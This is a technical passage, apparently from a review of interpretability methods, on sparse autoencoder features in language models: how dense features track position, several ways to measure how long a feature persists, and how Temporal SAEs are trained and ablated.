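Sun and colleagues found evidence that dense features reflect the hidden states an SAE is trained on and are not simply a by-product of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25, found the directions spanned by its dense features, and set that part of every hidden state to zero. A new SAE trained on what remained had very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still had many dense ones. If training produced dense features whatever the data, they should have come back in both cases. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

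This is good evidence that dense features as a group reflect something in the hidden states, but weaker evidence about the ones that track position, because layer 25 is the model's last. Many dense features there concern the first letter of the next token or how uncertain the prediction is, while the features that track sentences and paragraphs are mostly in early layers. Sun and colleagues also say they could explain fewer than half of all dense features.

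Most of the densest features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Feature activations cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. If a position signal runs from negative to positive over a long text, one feature fades out and the other fades in halfway through, which looks like a change of subject. The projection onto either decoder direction would show one smooth trend.

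Newer dictionaries may contain no dense features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with a penalty on features that fire very often. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented such features from forming. If Gemma 3 tracks position as Gemma 2 does, the position signal must then be divided among features that fire less often or end up in the reconstruction error. Finding no position-tracking features in this suite is therefore weak evidence about the model, and it is better to test the hidden states directly.

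### Two tests for a single feature

The first test measures what share of a feature's variance position alone explains:

$$R_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid t]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f_j)}.$$

One runs many texts of equal length, averages the feature's activation at each position, and divides the variance of these averages by the variance of all the activations. This ratio, $R_j$, is 1 if position completely determines the activation and 0 if the average is the same at every position. Values near 0 or 1 for every feature would mean that the dictionary separates position from content. $R_j$ also detects features that fire only in a narrow range of positions, which a rank correlation can miss. For example, a feature that fires only between positions 500 and 520 of 1,024 has a rank correlation with position of about zero, because it is inactive at about as many positions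 before that range as after it.

Some variance between positions arises by chance. With 1,000 texts, a feature unrelated to position has an expected $R_j$ of about 0.001, but a persistent feature can have a much higher $R_j$ by chance because its activations at neighbouring positions rise and fall together. Shifting each text's activations by a random number of positions, with those that run off the end moved back to the start, breaks the link to position but keeps the persistence. Repeating this many times and recalculating $R_j$ each time shows how high it can get by chance.

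$R_j$ can be low even when position strongly affects a feature. Suppose a feature is active, always with a value of 1, on 20% of tokens in the first half of each text and never in the second half. Its average activation is 0.2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The variance of these averages across positions is 0.01 and the variance of all activations is 0.09, so $R_j$ is only 0.11. Most of the variance comes from differences between tokens within the first half. One should therefore look at the curve of averages as well as $R_j$.

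$R_j$ also cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of what people tend to write there. Titles and introductions come first, so a feature for introductions would have a high $R_j$ even if it didn't track position. Starting each input at a random point in its document reduces this problem. Differences in what people write at each position may also explain why intrinsic dimension grows along a text.

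The second test avoids it by placing the same passage at different distances, or offsets, from the start. For example, one could put 50, 500 or 1,500 tokens of filler text before a 100-token passage about photosynthesis. The filler may itself affect the feature, so each offset needs perhaps twenty different fillers of the same kind. One then averages the feature's activation over the passage and compares how much this average varies with offset and with filler.

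Suppose the average activation is 4.0 at an offset of 50, 3.9 at 500 and 1.2 at 1,500, while changing the filler usually moves it by 0.3. The feature is reliable at the first two offsets and unreliable at the third. The projection $p_j$ helps explain the drop. If it falls along with the activation, the hidden state has changed, and the model may represent the topic more weakly after so much other text. If it stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the SAE's encoder or competition from other features.

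In GPT-2, one can also isolate the effect of the position vectors by keeping the text fixed and changing only the position numbers, for example by labelling the first token as position 500. This has no effect in a model with purely rotary encoding, because adding 500 to every position leaves all distances unchanged. In such a model, a token's position is only the amount of text before it, so an offset test always changes the context too, which is why the filler text matters.

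*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a related control when training SAEs on averages over chunks of text. It processes two adjacent chunks from a document separately, restarting the position numbers for each and blocking attention between them. Any similarity between the chunks must then come from their own words or from patterns that recur at the same positions in every chunk. Someone studying a single feature could run a passage both alone and in its original place to measure how much of the feature's activation depends on earlier text. The comparison should exclude the new first token that the passage gets when run alone, along with any other outliers.

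### How far recent dictionaries have been tested

Training contexts are still short compared with the documents and transcripts people want to study. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text with a context length of 1,024 tokens. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses the same length for an SAE that activates more features when the text is more complex. Delisle and Tan cut texts off at 128 tokens for the dictionaries they trained themselves.

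The length of the training texts is harder to find for the large public suites. *Qwen-Scope* does not give it in its description of SAE training. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the training method of the first Gemma Scope (2024) and discuss only what they changed, so readers have to look up other settings in the earlier report. They then finetuned the SAEs for chat models on conversations, whose lengths may differ from those of the original training texts.

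*AdaptiveK* is unusual in reporting quality at individual positions. For Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between hidden state and reconstruction stays between 0.954 and 0.957 at six positions from 10 to 1,000. The unexplained variance differs more, at 21% for position 10 and 17% to 18% for the later positions. The SAE also activates fewer features at position 10 (267) than at position 1,000 (290). According to the paper, the SAE was trained only on the last hidden state from each 1,024-token context, so the results are encouraging about earlier positions but do not show what happens beyond that length.

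The longest check comes from Delisle and Tan, who tested a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on contexts of up to 2,049 tokens. They report averages for each context length:

| Context length | Variance in the dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The content error falls slightly as contexts get longer, but the total error is five times as high for the longest contexts as for the shortest. This resembles the failure in GPT-2, but here the total rises because first tokens are a smaller share of the longest contexts (one token in 2,049, compared with one in 128 in the shortest). Their large, easily reconstructed outliers therefore make up less of the variance. The formula given earlier reproduces all three totals. For the longest contexts, it gives 0.67 × 0.178 = 0.119.

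These averages make a broad failure at later positions unlikely. If the first 512 positions of a long context have the same content error as a 512-token context, the remaining 1,537 must have an average error of about 0.17. A sharp rise confined to the last fifty or so tokens could still go unnoticed. Delisle and Tan do not give this SAE's training context length alongside the results, so it is unclear whether 2,049 tokens exceeds it. The comparison also does not include added language-model loss.

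No one appears to have published a plot of an SAE's quality at each position over several thousand tokens. Evidence from Pythia suggests that rotary models may avoid the failure seen in GPT-2, but it comes from two small models. Anyone who wants to follow a feature through a 10,000-token transcript will have to make that plot for the SAE they use. If quality worsens beyond some position, the simplest option is to end the study there. The layer-0 researchers suggested that finetuning on a small amount of longer text might fix the problem, but did not try it. Finetuning can also change what a feature responds to, so its label would need rechecking.

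## Measuring how long a feature persists

Several methods can measure how long a feature lasts, and they can give completely different results even when the SAE works well at every position studied. In a hypothetical 1,000-token text, a long feature is active on every token from 201 to 300, and a brief feature is active only on token 250. Both have an activation of 6 whenever they are active.

### Run length

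The simplest measure is run length, the number of consecutive tokens on which a feature is active. A run from token $s$ to token $e$ has length $e - s + 1$, which gives 100 for the long feature and 1 for the brief one.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured run lengths in public SAEs for five models. It used only the 1,000 most active features at each layer, because rarer features have too few runs for a reliable average. Most runs were very short. In Gemma-2-2B, on text from the Pile, the mean run length was 1.1 tokens at the first layer and rose to 1.8 deeper in the model.

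Some of that length is due to chance. A feature that is active on a fraction $b$ of tokens, independently at each one, has runs of mean length $1/(1-b)$, or 1.05 tokens if $b$ is 5%. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, the mean run was between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens. This is higher than the formula gives because many features are concentrated in a few texts, where their active tokens are often adjacent even after shuffling. In the deeper layers, the real order of the tokens therefore adds about half a token to the average run. A few features have mean runs of tens of tokens, but fewer than 1% at any layer average more than 25.

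The mean can also hide long runs. Suppose a feature has 99 runs of one token and one run of 100 tokens. Its mean run length is about 2, although about half of its active tokens belong to the long run. Weighting each run by its length gives a mean of about 51, which is the expected length of the run containing a randomly chosen active token. Someone looking for topic features should report both means.

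Gaps are a bigger problem. If the long feature were inactive on every tenth token, its single run of 100 tokens would become ten runs of 9. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that, for a typical feature, 5% to 11% of runs were followed by one inactive token and then another run. Joining these runs raised the mean length by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer, but did not change which layers had the longest runs. Joining runs across longer gaps is riskier because it can make separate mentions of a word look like one long topic.

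Finally, no measured run can be longer than the text sample. Cagnetta and Acevedo cut their samples to between 150 and 225 tokens, so a feature that would have lasted for 500 tokens counts as 225 at most. If a run is still going when the sample ends, its measured length is only a lower limit on how long the feature would have lasted.

### Re-activation and autocorrelation

The re-activation ratio ignores what happens between two tokens. It is the chance that a feature is active $\tau$ tokens after it was last seen active, divided by its base rate:

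$$A_j(\tau) = \frac{P\big(f_j^{(t+\tau)} > 0 \,\big|\, f_j^{(t)} > 0\big)}{P\big(f_j > 0\big)}.$$

Here "last seen active" means any active token $t$, whether or not the feature fires again before $t+\tau$. A ratio of 1 means the feature is as likely to be active at that distance as anywhere else. At a lag of 10, 90 of the long feature's 100 active tokens have another active token ten places later. Its base rate is 10%, so the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The brief feature has a ratio of 0 at this lag.

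Measuring at an exact lag can give odd results if a feature switches on and off between nearby tokens. If the long feature were active only on every second token, its ratio would be 18 at a lag of 10 and 0 at a lag of 11. Counting any activation within a window avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues count how often one feature activates within 16 tokens of another and divide by the count expected by chance. The same calculation works for a single feature if it excludes the starting token.

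The flickering version scores 18 and the steady version 9 because flickering halves the base rate. The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the base rate, so a feature active on 0.1% of tokens can reach 1,000, while one active on half the tokens can reach only 2. Ranking features by this ratio is therefore misleading unless their base rates are similar. Reporting the probability itself (0.9 in both versions) makes the comparison clearer.

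The re-activation ratio also depends on whether the base rate is measured over the whole collection or within a document. Suppose 2% of documents are in French, and a feature is active on a random half of the tokens in those documents and nowhere else. Its base rate in the whole collection is 1%, so its re-activation ratio is 50 at lags of both 1 and 500. Within a French document, its base rate is 50% and the ratio is 1, because activation at one token doesn't change the probability of activation at the next. The feature's persistence in the first measurement therefore comes entirely from the document's language.

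Autocorrelation also takes the strength of the activation into account:

$$\rho_j(\tau) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(f_j^{(t)},\, f_j^{(t+\tau)}\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f_j)}.$$

A feature's autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ is the correlation between its activation and its activation $\tau$ tokens later. The autocorrelation that Lubana and colleagues measured compares whole hidden states, so it cannot show which features persist. If a feature always has the same strength when active, with base rate $b$ and re-activation probability $P$, the formula reduces to $(P-b)/(1-b)$. At a lag of 10, the long feature's autocorrelation is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.89, and the brief feature's is approximately 0. Unlike the re-activation ratio, autocorrelation has a maximum of 1 at any base rate.

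A single strong activation can greatly reduce the autocorrelation. The long feature has an autocorrelation of 0.99 at a lag of 1, but this would fall to 0.14 if one of its 100 activations were 30 times as large as the others. That token would account for most of the variance, and its neighbours' activations would be much smaller. Repeating the calculation with 1 for tokens where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere shows whether a few large values are causing a low autocorrelation.

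Measuring autocorrelation also requires choosing whether to subtract the feature's average over the whole collection or over each text. Subtracting the collection average preserves differences between texts, as in the French example, so the autocorrelation may never fall to zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo saw such a plateau in the autocorrelation of hidden states, and it disappeared when they subtracted each text's own mean. They point out that this mean may contain information relevant to the whole text, so subtracting it may remove more than noise. A topic feature with a constant activation throughout a text has no variance after this subtraction, so its autocorrelation is undefined.

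*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this measure to video. The average autocorrelation between consecutive frames was 0.435 in the vision model's own representation, 0.277 in a standard SAE, and 0.299 in an SAE trained to give similar features to neighbouring frames. This is good evidence that the standard SAE loses continuity. But these figures cover a lag of only one frame and are averaged over the dictionary, so we can't tell from them how long the remaining continuity lasts or which features have it.

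### The smoothness score

Bhalla and colleagues measure how abruptly activations change. For a text $s$ in which $n'$ features are active at least once, they compute

$$\Delta_s = \frac{1}{n'} \sum_{j=1}^{n'} \max_{t} \frac{\big|f_j^{(t)} - f_j^{(t-1)}\big|}{\big\|x_t - x_{t-1}\big\|},$$

and then average $\Delta_s$ over many texts. Lower is smoother. For each feature, the score divides every jump between neighbouring tokens by the change in the hidden state at that step, and keeps only the largest result. The division means that a feature can change a lot without penalty where the hidden state also changes a lot.

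Suppose the hidden state changes by 40 units at every step. The long feature jumps from 0 to 6 at token 201 and back to 0 at token 301, so its largest ratio of activation change to hidden-state change is 6/40 = 0.15. The brief feature makes the same two jumps one token apart and also gets 0.15. The 99 steps on which the long feature stays constant have no effect on the maximum.

| Measure | Long feature | Brief feature |
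|---|---|---|
| Run length | 100 | 1 |
| Re-activation ratio at lag 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Autocorrelation at lag 10 | 0.89 | About 0 |
| Smoothness score | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The score can even be better for the less persistent feature. A feature that switches between 0 and 1 at every token scores 1/40 = 0.025, which makes it six times smoother than the long feature by this measure. Bhalla and colleagues note that the score can be read as an average Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output changes for a given change in its input. That reading is fair, since the score measures how strongly features react to changes in the hidden state, not how long they last.

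To compare smoothness scores between two dictionaries, the decoder columns need to have the same length in both. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the score. Longer texts also tend to give higher scores, because they contain more steps and the score keeps the largest jump. These effects matter because the differences being compared are small. Ordinary SAEs score between about 0.12 and 0.15 in the tests of Bhalla and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues.

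### Following the signal in the hidden state

All four measures so far use the SAE's activations. Luo and colleagues instead follow the projection $p_j$ of the hidden state onto the feature's decoder direction. They define empirical persistence as

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \,\big|\, f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \,\big|\, f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}.$$

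(This $R_j$ is unrelated to the one used above for the share of variance explained by position.) The denominator is how far the projection rises above its overall average at tokens where the feature is active. The numerator is how far above that average it remains $\tau$ tokens later. For example, if the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 7 where the feature is active, and 4 at positions sixteen tokens later, then $R_j(16) = (4-1)/(7-1) = 0.5$.

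The feature does not have to be active at the later token. If the SAE activates it only when its score is above 5, a projection of 4 may well leave it inactive, even though half of the signal remains. The brief feature could therefore have a re-activation ratio of 0 and an $R_j$ of 0.5 at the same lag, because the ratio measures the SAE's output and $R_j$ measures the language model's hidden state.

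An experiment by Cagnetta and Acevedo supports the idea that a feature's signal can outlast its activation. They chose some of the longest runs of the most persistent features and removed each feature's direction from the hidden states in its run. They measured how much this reduced the similarity between those hidden states and a later reference token. The reduction is proportional to the projection at the reference token, so it roughly measures how much of the signal remains there.

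| Model, on the Pile | Reduction with the last active token as reference | Reduction one token after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.9% | 0.4% |

After the feature switched off, about two-thirds of the signal remained in Pythia but only about a tenth in Gemma-2-2B, so the gap between activation and projection varies greatly between models. These results come from unusually long runs at the deepest layer with an available SAE, and may not apply to typical features or to middle layers.

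A high $R_j$ can also come from a different feature. Suppose a general biology feature has an activation of 8, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that of a photosynthesis feature. The biology feature then adds 4 to the photosynthesis projection, even if the text has moved on to animals. Conversely, Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a model need not represent the same information along the same direction at every position. If that direction changes as the text goes on, $R_j$ falls although the information is still there.

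### Which tokens and features count

Luo and colleagues calculate $R_j$ at lags of 1, 4, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, in documents cut to at most 1,024 tokens. A token is an anchor for a given lag if the feature is active there and at least that many tokens follow it in the document. At a lag of 512, all anchors therefore come from the first half of the document, and documents of 512 tokens or fewer contribute none. Part of the difference between short and long lags may reflect this change in the sample. Using only anchors followed by at least 512 tokens at every lag would avoid the problem but discard some data.

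To stay in the analysis, a feature needs at least 256 activations, at least 64 anchors for each lag, and a clear rise in its projection when it is active. The last condition prevents division by a number close to zero. If the projection rises by only 0.01 at active tokens, an error of 0.02 in the numerator changes $R_j$ by 2. A related experiment used a minimum rise of 0.0001, which excludes only the most extreme cases.

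Requiring a minimum number of activations excludes many features. That related experiment used 128 documents, or at most 131,072 tokens, so a feature had to be active on about 0.2% of tokens to reach the minimum of 256 activations. In an SAE with 16,384 features and an average of 20 active per token, the average feature is active on only 0.12% of tokens. Testing on so little text captures the more common features but misses most specialised topics, a problem that using more text would solve.

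### Natural documents and the shuffled control

A feature's signal might last for ten tokens only because the sentence is ten tokens long. To separate the effect of the sentence from that of the document, Luo and colleagues built a shuffled control by joining sentences from different Pile documents so that no two neighbouring sentences came from the same one. The resulting text has normal sentences but no continuing subject.

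They tested BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For both models and both kinds of SAE, the median $R_j$ was high at a lag of 1 and then fell much more slowly in natural documents than in the shuffled control. It was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural documents, but reached approximately zero well before that in the control.

Luo and colleagues summarise the decline with a power law, in which $R_j(\tau)$ is proportional to $\tau^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ was about 0.32 in natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the control. One can convert these into the share of the lag-1 value that remains at a lag of 64:

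$$64^{-0.32} \approx 0.26, \qquad 64^{-0.87} \approx 0.027, \qquad 64^{-0.92} \approx 0.022.$$

About 26% of the signal remains in natural documents, compared with 2% to 3% in the control. Each time the lag doubles, the signal falls to about 80% of its previous value in natural documents and to 53% to 55% in the control. The fitted curve for natural documents gives 14% at a lag of 512 tokens.

The difference is roughly tenfold at a lag of 64, but the absolute signal is more modest. If $R_j(1)$ were 0.5, for example, 26% of it would be 0.13, so the projection would have lost 87% of its original rise. The median is also a poor guide to any particular feature, since Luo and colleagues found that persistence varies widely within a dictionary. A power law never quite reaches zero, so the control's figures at long lags come more from the fitted curve than from a measurable signal.

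The result is more striking next to the run lengths from Gemma-2-2B, which averaged at most 1.8 tokens. The two studies used different SAEs and selected features differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they fit the earlier explanation for gaps in topic features, that the SAE feature becomes inactive while the hidden state still contains the signal. Recurring activations could produce the same pattern, which is why the formula for $G_j$ above counts only inactive tokens.

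The control removes everything that a document's sentences have in common, including topic, language, formatting and repeated names, so it cannot show which of them causes the persistence. Its text is also unusual because the subject changes with every sentence. A model may come to rely less on earlier sentences in such text, and its signals might then fade faster than they would after one ordinary change of subject. The control would then exaggerate the difference.

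The shuffled control tests whether the signal depends on the document continuing, whereas the shuffle that Cagnetta and Acevedo used for run lengths tests whether token order matters within a text.

### What earlier activations add to the reconstruction

If part of a persistent signal is missing from the SAE's output, earlier activations should help to fill it in. Luo and colleagues test this with what they call context correction. They leave the SAE unchanged and add the activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to its reconstruction, with one learned weight per feature:

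$$\hat{x}_{\text{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_{\text{dec}}\big(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)}\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own weight. If a feature had an activation of 10 at the earlier token and its weight is 0.07, the correction adds 0.7 units along that feature's direction. Luo and colleagues fitted separate weights for each lag on 200 documents and measured the reduction in squared error on 100 others.

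| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Features with a positive weight at lag 1 | Mean weight at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 76% | 0.068 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 91% | 0.087 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | About 0.40% | 80% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | About 0.40% | 82% | 0.091 |

The control kept the same natural documents as targets but took the earlier activations from shuffled text. This made the reconstruction slightly worse, so the improvement depends on the real context. The control is weak, however, because activations from unrelated text have no information about the target. Activations from a distant part of the same document would be a better comparison, since they would show how much of the gain comes from recent tokens.

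The gains are too small to justify adding this correction to an SAE just to improve its reconstruction. The BatchTopK SAE for Pythia explains 94% of the variance, so removing 0.89% of the remaining error recovers only about 0.05% of the total variance. For Gemma, where the SAE explains 73%, the gain is about 0.1% of the total.

The gain can be small even when a feature persists, because a topic feature that stays active throughout a passage is already part of the reconstruction at every token, so the correction has nothing to add. The experiment measures only the persistent signal that the SAE misses and that a fixed weight for each feature can recover. In Gemma, the gain fell to about 0.02% at a lag of 16, although the projections stayed above average for hundreds of tokens. In Pythia, it was still 0.22% for BatchTopK and 0.13% for Matryoshka at a lag of 32.

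The signs of the weights are more informative than the size of the gain. If earlier activations were irrelevant, about half of the weights should be positive by chance, but 76% to 91% were. The mean weight in the shuffled control was close to zero.

The positive weights have two possible explanations. The SAE may have switched a feature off while its signal was still present. Or the feature may be active at both tokens but slightly too weak at the second, so that a positive weight corrects the underestimate. Only the first case involves a gap. Fitting each weight using only tokens where the feature is inactive would distinguish the two cases.

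Luo and colleagues also let each past feature add the directions of eight others. Choosing the eight with the closest decoder directions improved the reconstruction more than choosing features that often activate nearby. They conclude that the useful information from earlier tokens lies mainly along each feature's own direction. This supports following one direction at a time, as $R_j$ does, at least for the part of the signal that the SAE misses.

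### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the feature stay active without a break? | Run length | One-token gaps and runs cut off by the end of the text |
| Is the feature likely to be active again at a given distance? | Re-activation ratio | The base rate, in the whole collection and in each document |
| Does the strength of the feature change slowly? | Autocorrelation | A few very large activations |
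| How sharply does the feature react to changes in the hidden state? | Smoothness score | The scale of the activations and the length of the texts |
| Does the hidden state keep the signal after the feature fires? | $R_j(\tau)$, in natural and shuffled text | Later activations and features with similar directions |
| Does the SAE miss a signal that earlier activations could supply? | Context correction | Whether the feature is inactive at the later token |

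For a suspected topic feature, the re-activation probability and $R_j(\tau)$ are good measures to start with. If both stay high, the SAE is tracking a signal that persists in the hidden state. If only $R_j(\tau)$ stays high, the SAE is probably missing the signal, and lowering its activation threshold may recover it.

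## Choosing a dictionary: features trained to agree across tokens or predicted from context

Lowering an SAE's activation threshold can recover a persistent signal only if the dictionary already has a feature for it. The alternative is to train a new dictionary that treats neighbouring tokens as related. Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds a training term that pushes some features to activate similarly on adjacent tokens. Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis predicts part of each hidden state from earlier tokens and uses sparse features only for the rest.

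### High-level and low-level variables

Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model of how a speaker produces text. Each new token depends on what the speaker has already said, on high-level variables $h_t$ such as meaning and intent, and on low-level variables $l_t$ such as a word's grammatical gender. A language model that reads the text then encodes both $h_t$ and $l_t$ in its hidden state, $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$.

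They assume that $h_t$ is roughly the same at any two tokens of a sequence, and that $h_t$ alone can reconstruct the hidden state to within some error $\epsilon$, with $l_t$ accounting for the rest.

The first assumption is reasonable within a passage on one subject and fails where the subject changes. That failure does little harm in training, because the method compares adjacent tokens and few adjacent pairs span a change of subject. The second assumption is more doubtful. In the earlier example, the topic contributed 3 units to the hidden state and a word-specific feature contributed 10. If real hidden states look like that, the high-level variables alone reconstruct them poorly, and the assumption holds only with a large $\epsilon$.

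### The two parts of the training loss

The Temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its dictionary for high-level features and leaves the other 80% for low-level ones. With 16,384 features, that makes about 3,300 high-level and 13,100 low-level features. If $h$ is the number of high-level features, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x_t) = \big\|x_t - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{0:h}\, f_{0:h}(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\|^2 + \big\|x_t - \big(W^{\text{dec}} f(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\|^2.$$

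This is the Matryoshka loss with two dictionary sizes. The high-level features have to reconstruct the hidden state by themselves in the first term and together with the low-level features in the second. The low-level features appear only in the second term, so they learn whatever the high-level features leave out.

As a side effect, the high-level group cannot specialise completely in topics, because it must also reconstruct the word-specific part of the hidden state. When Bhalla and colleagues tested the two groups separately, they found grammatical information spread about equally between them, which they attribute to the nested loss. A feature in the "high-level" group is therefore not necessarily about meaning.

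The second part of the loss is what makes the method temporal. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens. Write $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ for those at the earlier token, and $s$ for cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(j)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}{\sum_{i} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}.$$

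The first sum compares each later token with $N$ candidates for the token before it, and the loss is low if the true predecessor has the most similar high-level features. The second sum does the same in the other direction. Bhalla and colleagues add this loss to the reconstruction loss with a weight of 1.0 and put no temporal constraint on the low-level features.

### Why the loss needs unrelated tokens

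The candidates from other pairs, called negative examples, are included to stop the model from learning features that never change. Such features would perfectly satisfy a simpler penalty on the difference between neighbouring activations, $\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|^2$, but would carry no information about the text.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs, one from a biology text and one from a finance text. The table compares three ways the high-level features could behave, assuming that any feature that stays active keeps the same strength.

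| High-level features | Similarity to the true neighbour | Similarity to the other text | Each half of the contrastive loss | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every token of both texts | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Completely different at every token | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | High |
| One fixed set for each text | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

Constant features do no better on the contrastive loss than features with no continuity, because they make every candidate equally similar. Only features that stay the same within a text and differ between texts reduce the loss. The plain penalty is the same for these features as for constant ones.

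This Temporal SAE loss has a narrow range because SAE activations are never negative, which keeps the cosine similarities between 0 and 1. With 1,000 pairs in a batch, each half of the loss is 6.91 for constant features and 5.91 for perfect ones, so a training run that levels off near 6 may be working well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a linear loss, which compares the average similarity of neighbours with that of unrelated tokens, might suit sparse activations better, but leave it for future work.

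The negative examples also determine what kind of persistent information the features capture. Bhalla and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so most of the negatives come from other documents. Features can then reduce the loss by encoding any lasting difference between documents, whether it is the topic, the language or a website's page template. The loss doesn't favour the topic over the template, which is the same weakness that Gulati and Nemenman found with their pendulum videos.

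The trained encoder still processes one hidden state at a time, so a high-level feature that stays active over a passage must be responding to something in each hidden state.

### Reconstruction quality

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token. Their Matryoshka baseline has the same 20/80 split, so it differs from the Temporal SAE mainly in lacking the contrastive loss. Luo and colleagues later retrained all three kinds of SAE on the same layers with about 500 million tokens each. The table shows the share of variance explained and the share of features that fired at least once in testing.

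| Model and SAE | Variance explained, Bhalla | Variance explained, Luo | Features that fired, Bhalla | Features that fired, Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 95% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 95% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| Pythia, Temporal | 94% | 93% | 87% | 79% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 76% | 73% | 66% | 92% |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 75% | 72% | 76% | 87% |
| Gemma, Temporal | 75% | 70% | 78% | 75% |

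In the original tests, the contrastive loss lowered explained variance by at most one percentage point compared with either baseline. In the replication, the Temporal SAE came last for Gemma, three points behind BatchTopK, and had the most unused features in both models.

One difference between the studies is how they weight the two terms of the reconstruction loss. The formula Bhalla and colleagues give weights them equally, while Luo and colleagues used 0.2 for the high-level term and 0.8 for the other. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap. The shares of features that fired also depend on how much text each team tested, so they are comparable only within a column.

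Feature absorption hardly changed. On a standard benchmark, the average absorption score was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Training features to agree across tokens could reduce absorption, since a general feature that drops out at "Lily" makes neighbouring tokens less similar. But the benchmark is a poor test of whether topic features have fewer gaps, because it tests features for the first letter of a word, which should not persist across tokens anyway.

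Training also needs more memory, because every token in a batch comes with the token before it. The evidence on larger models is limited. Bhalla and colleagues trained one Temporal SAE on Llama-3.1-8B for a fifth of the usual number of steps and reported only a visualisation of its features.

### What happens when parts of the method change

Bhalla and colleagues tried four changes on Pythia. They paired each token with a random one from roughly the previous 25 instead of its immediate neighbour, made the high-level group larger, made it smaller, and replaced the contrastive loss with the plain penalty. To see what the features represented, they trained simple classifiers on five features at a time to identify a token's subject area, the question it came from, or its part of speech, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The table gives the difference from the standard Temporal SAE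 in percentage points.

| Change | Variance explained | Features that fired | Subject area | Particular question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier token | 0 | −5 | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| 50% high-level features | −1 | +1 | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| 10% high-level features | 0 | −7 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Plain similarity penalty | +1 | +6 | −7 | −10 | +1 |

These results have no error bars, so changes of one or two points mean little. But pairing with a random earlier token made it much easier to identify the particular question and no easier to identify its subject. One would expect this if the loss favours anything that distinguishes one text from another. A question's names and phrasing distinguish it from other questions on the same subject, and a feature that tracks them can persist without being a topic feature.

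Giving half the dictionary to high-level features had a similar effect. The size of the high-level group therefore changes what the dictionary represents, and the model of speech production is no basis for preferring 20% to 50%.

The plain penalty did not cause the collapse that the negative examples are meant to prevent. More features fired than before, and the reconstruction was slightly better. The nested loss probably prevented the collapse, since high-level features that never changed could not reconstruct hidden states that do. At this weight, the negative examples therefore seem to matter more for making features specific to a text than for preventing collapse, which fits the drops of 7 and 10 points without them.

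The penalty also made the high-level features less smooth, raising their smoothness score (higher is less smooth) by 0.07 to about 0.16. The Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal term, scores 0.12. This is odd because the penalty is meant to reduce differences between neighbouring tokens, and the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Temporal Feature Analysis: predicting part of the hidden state

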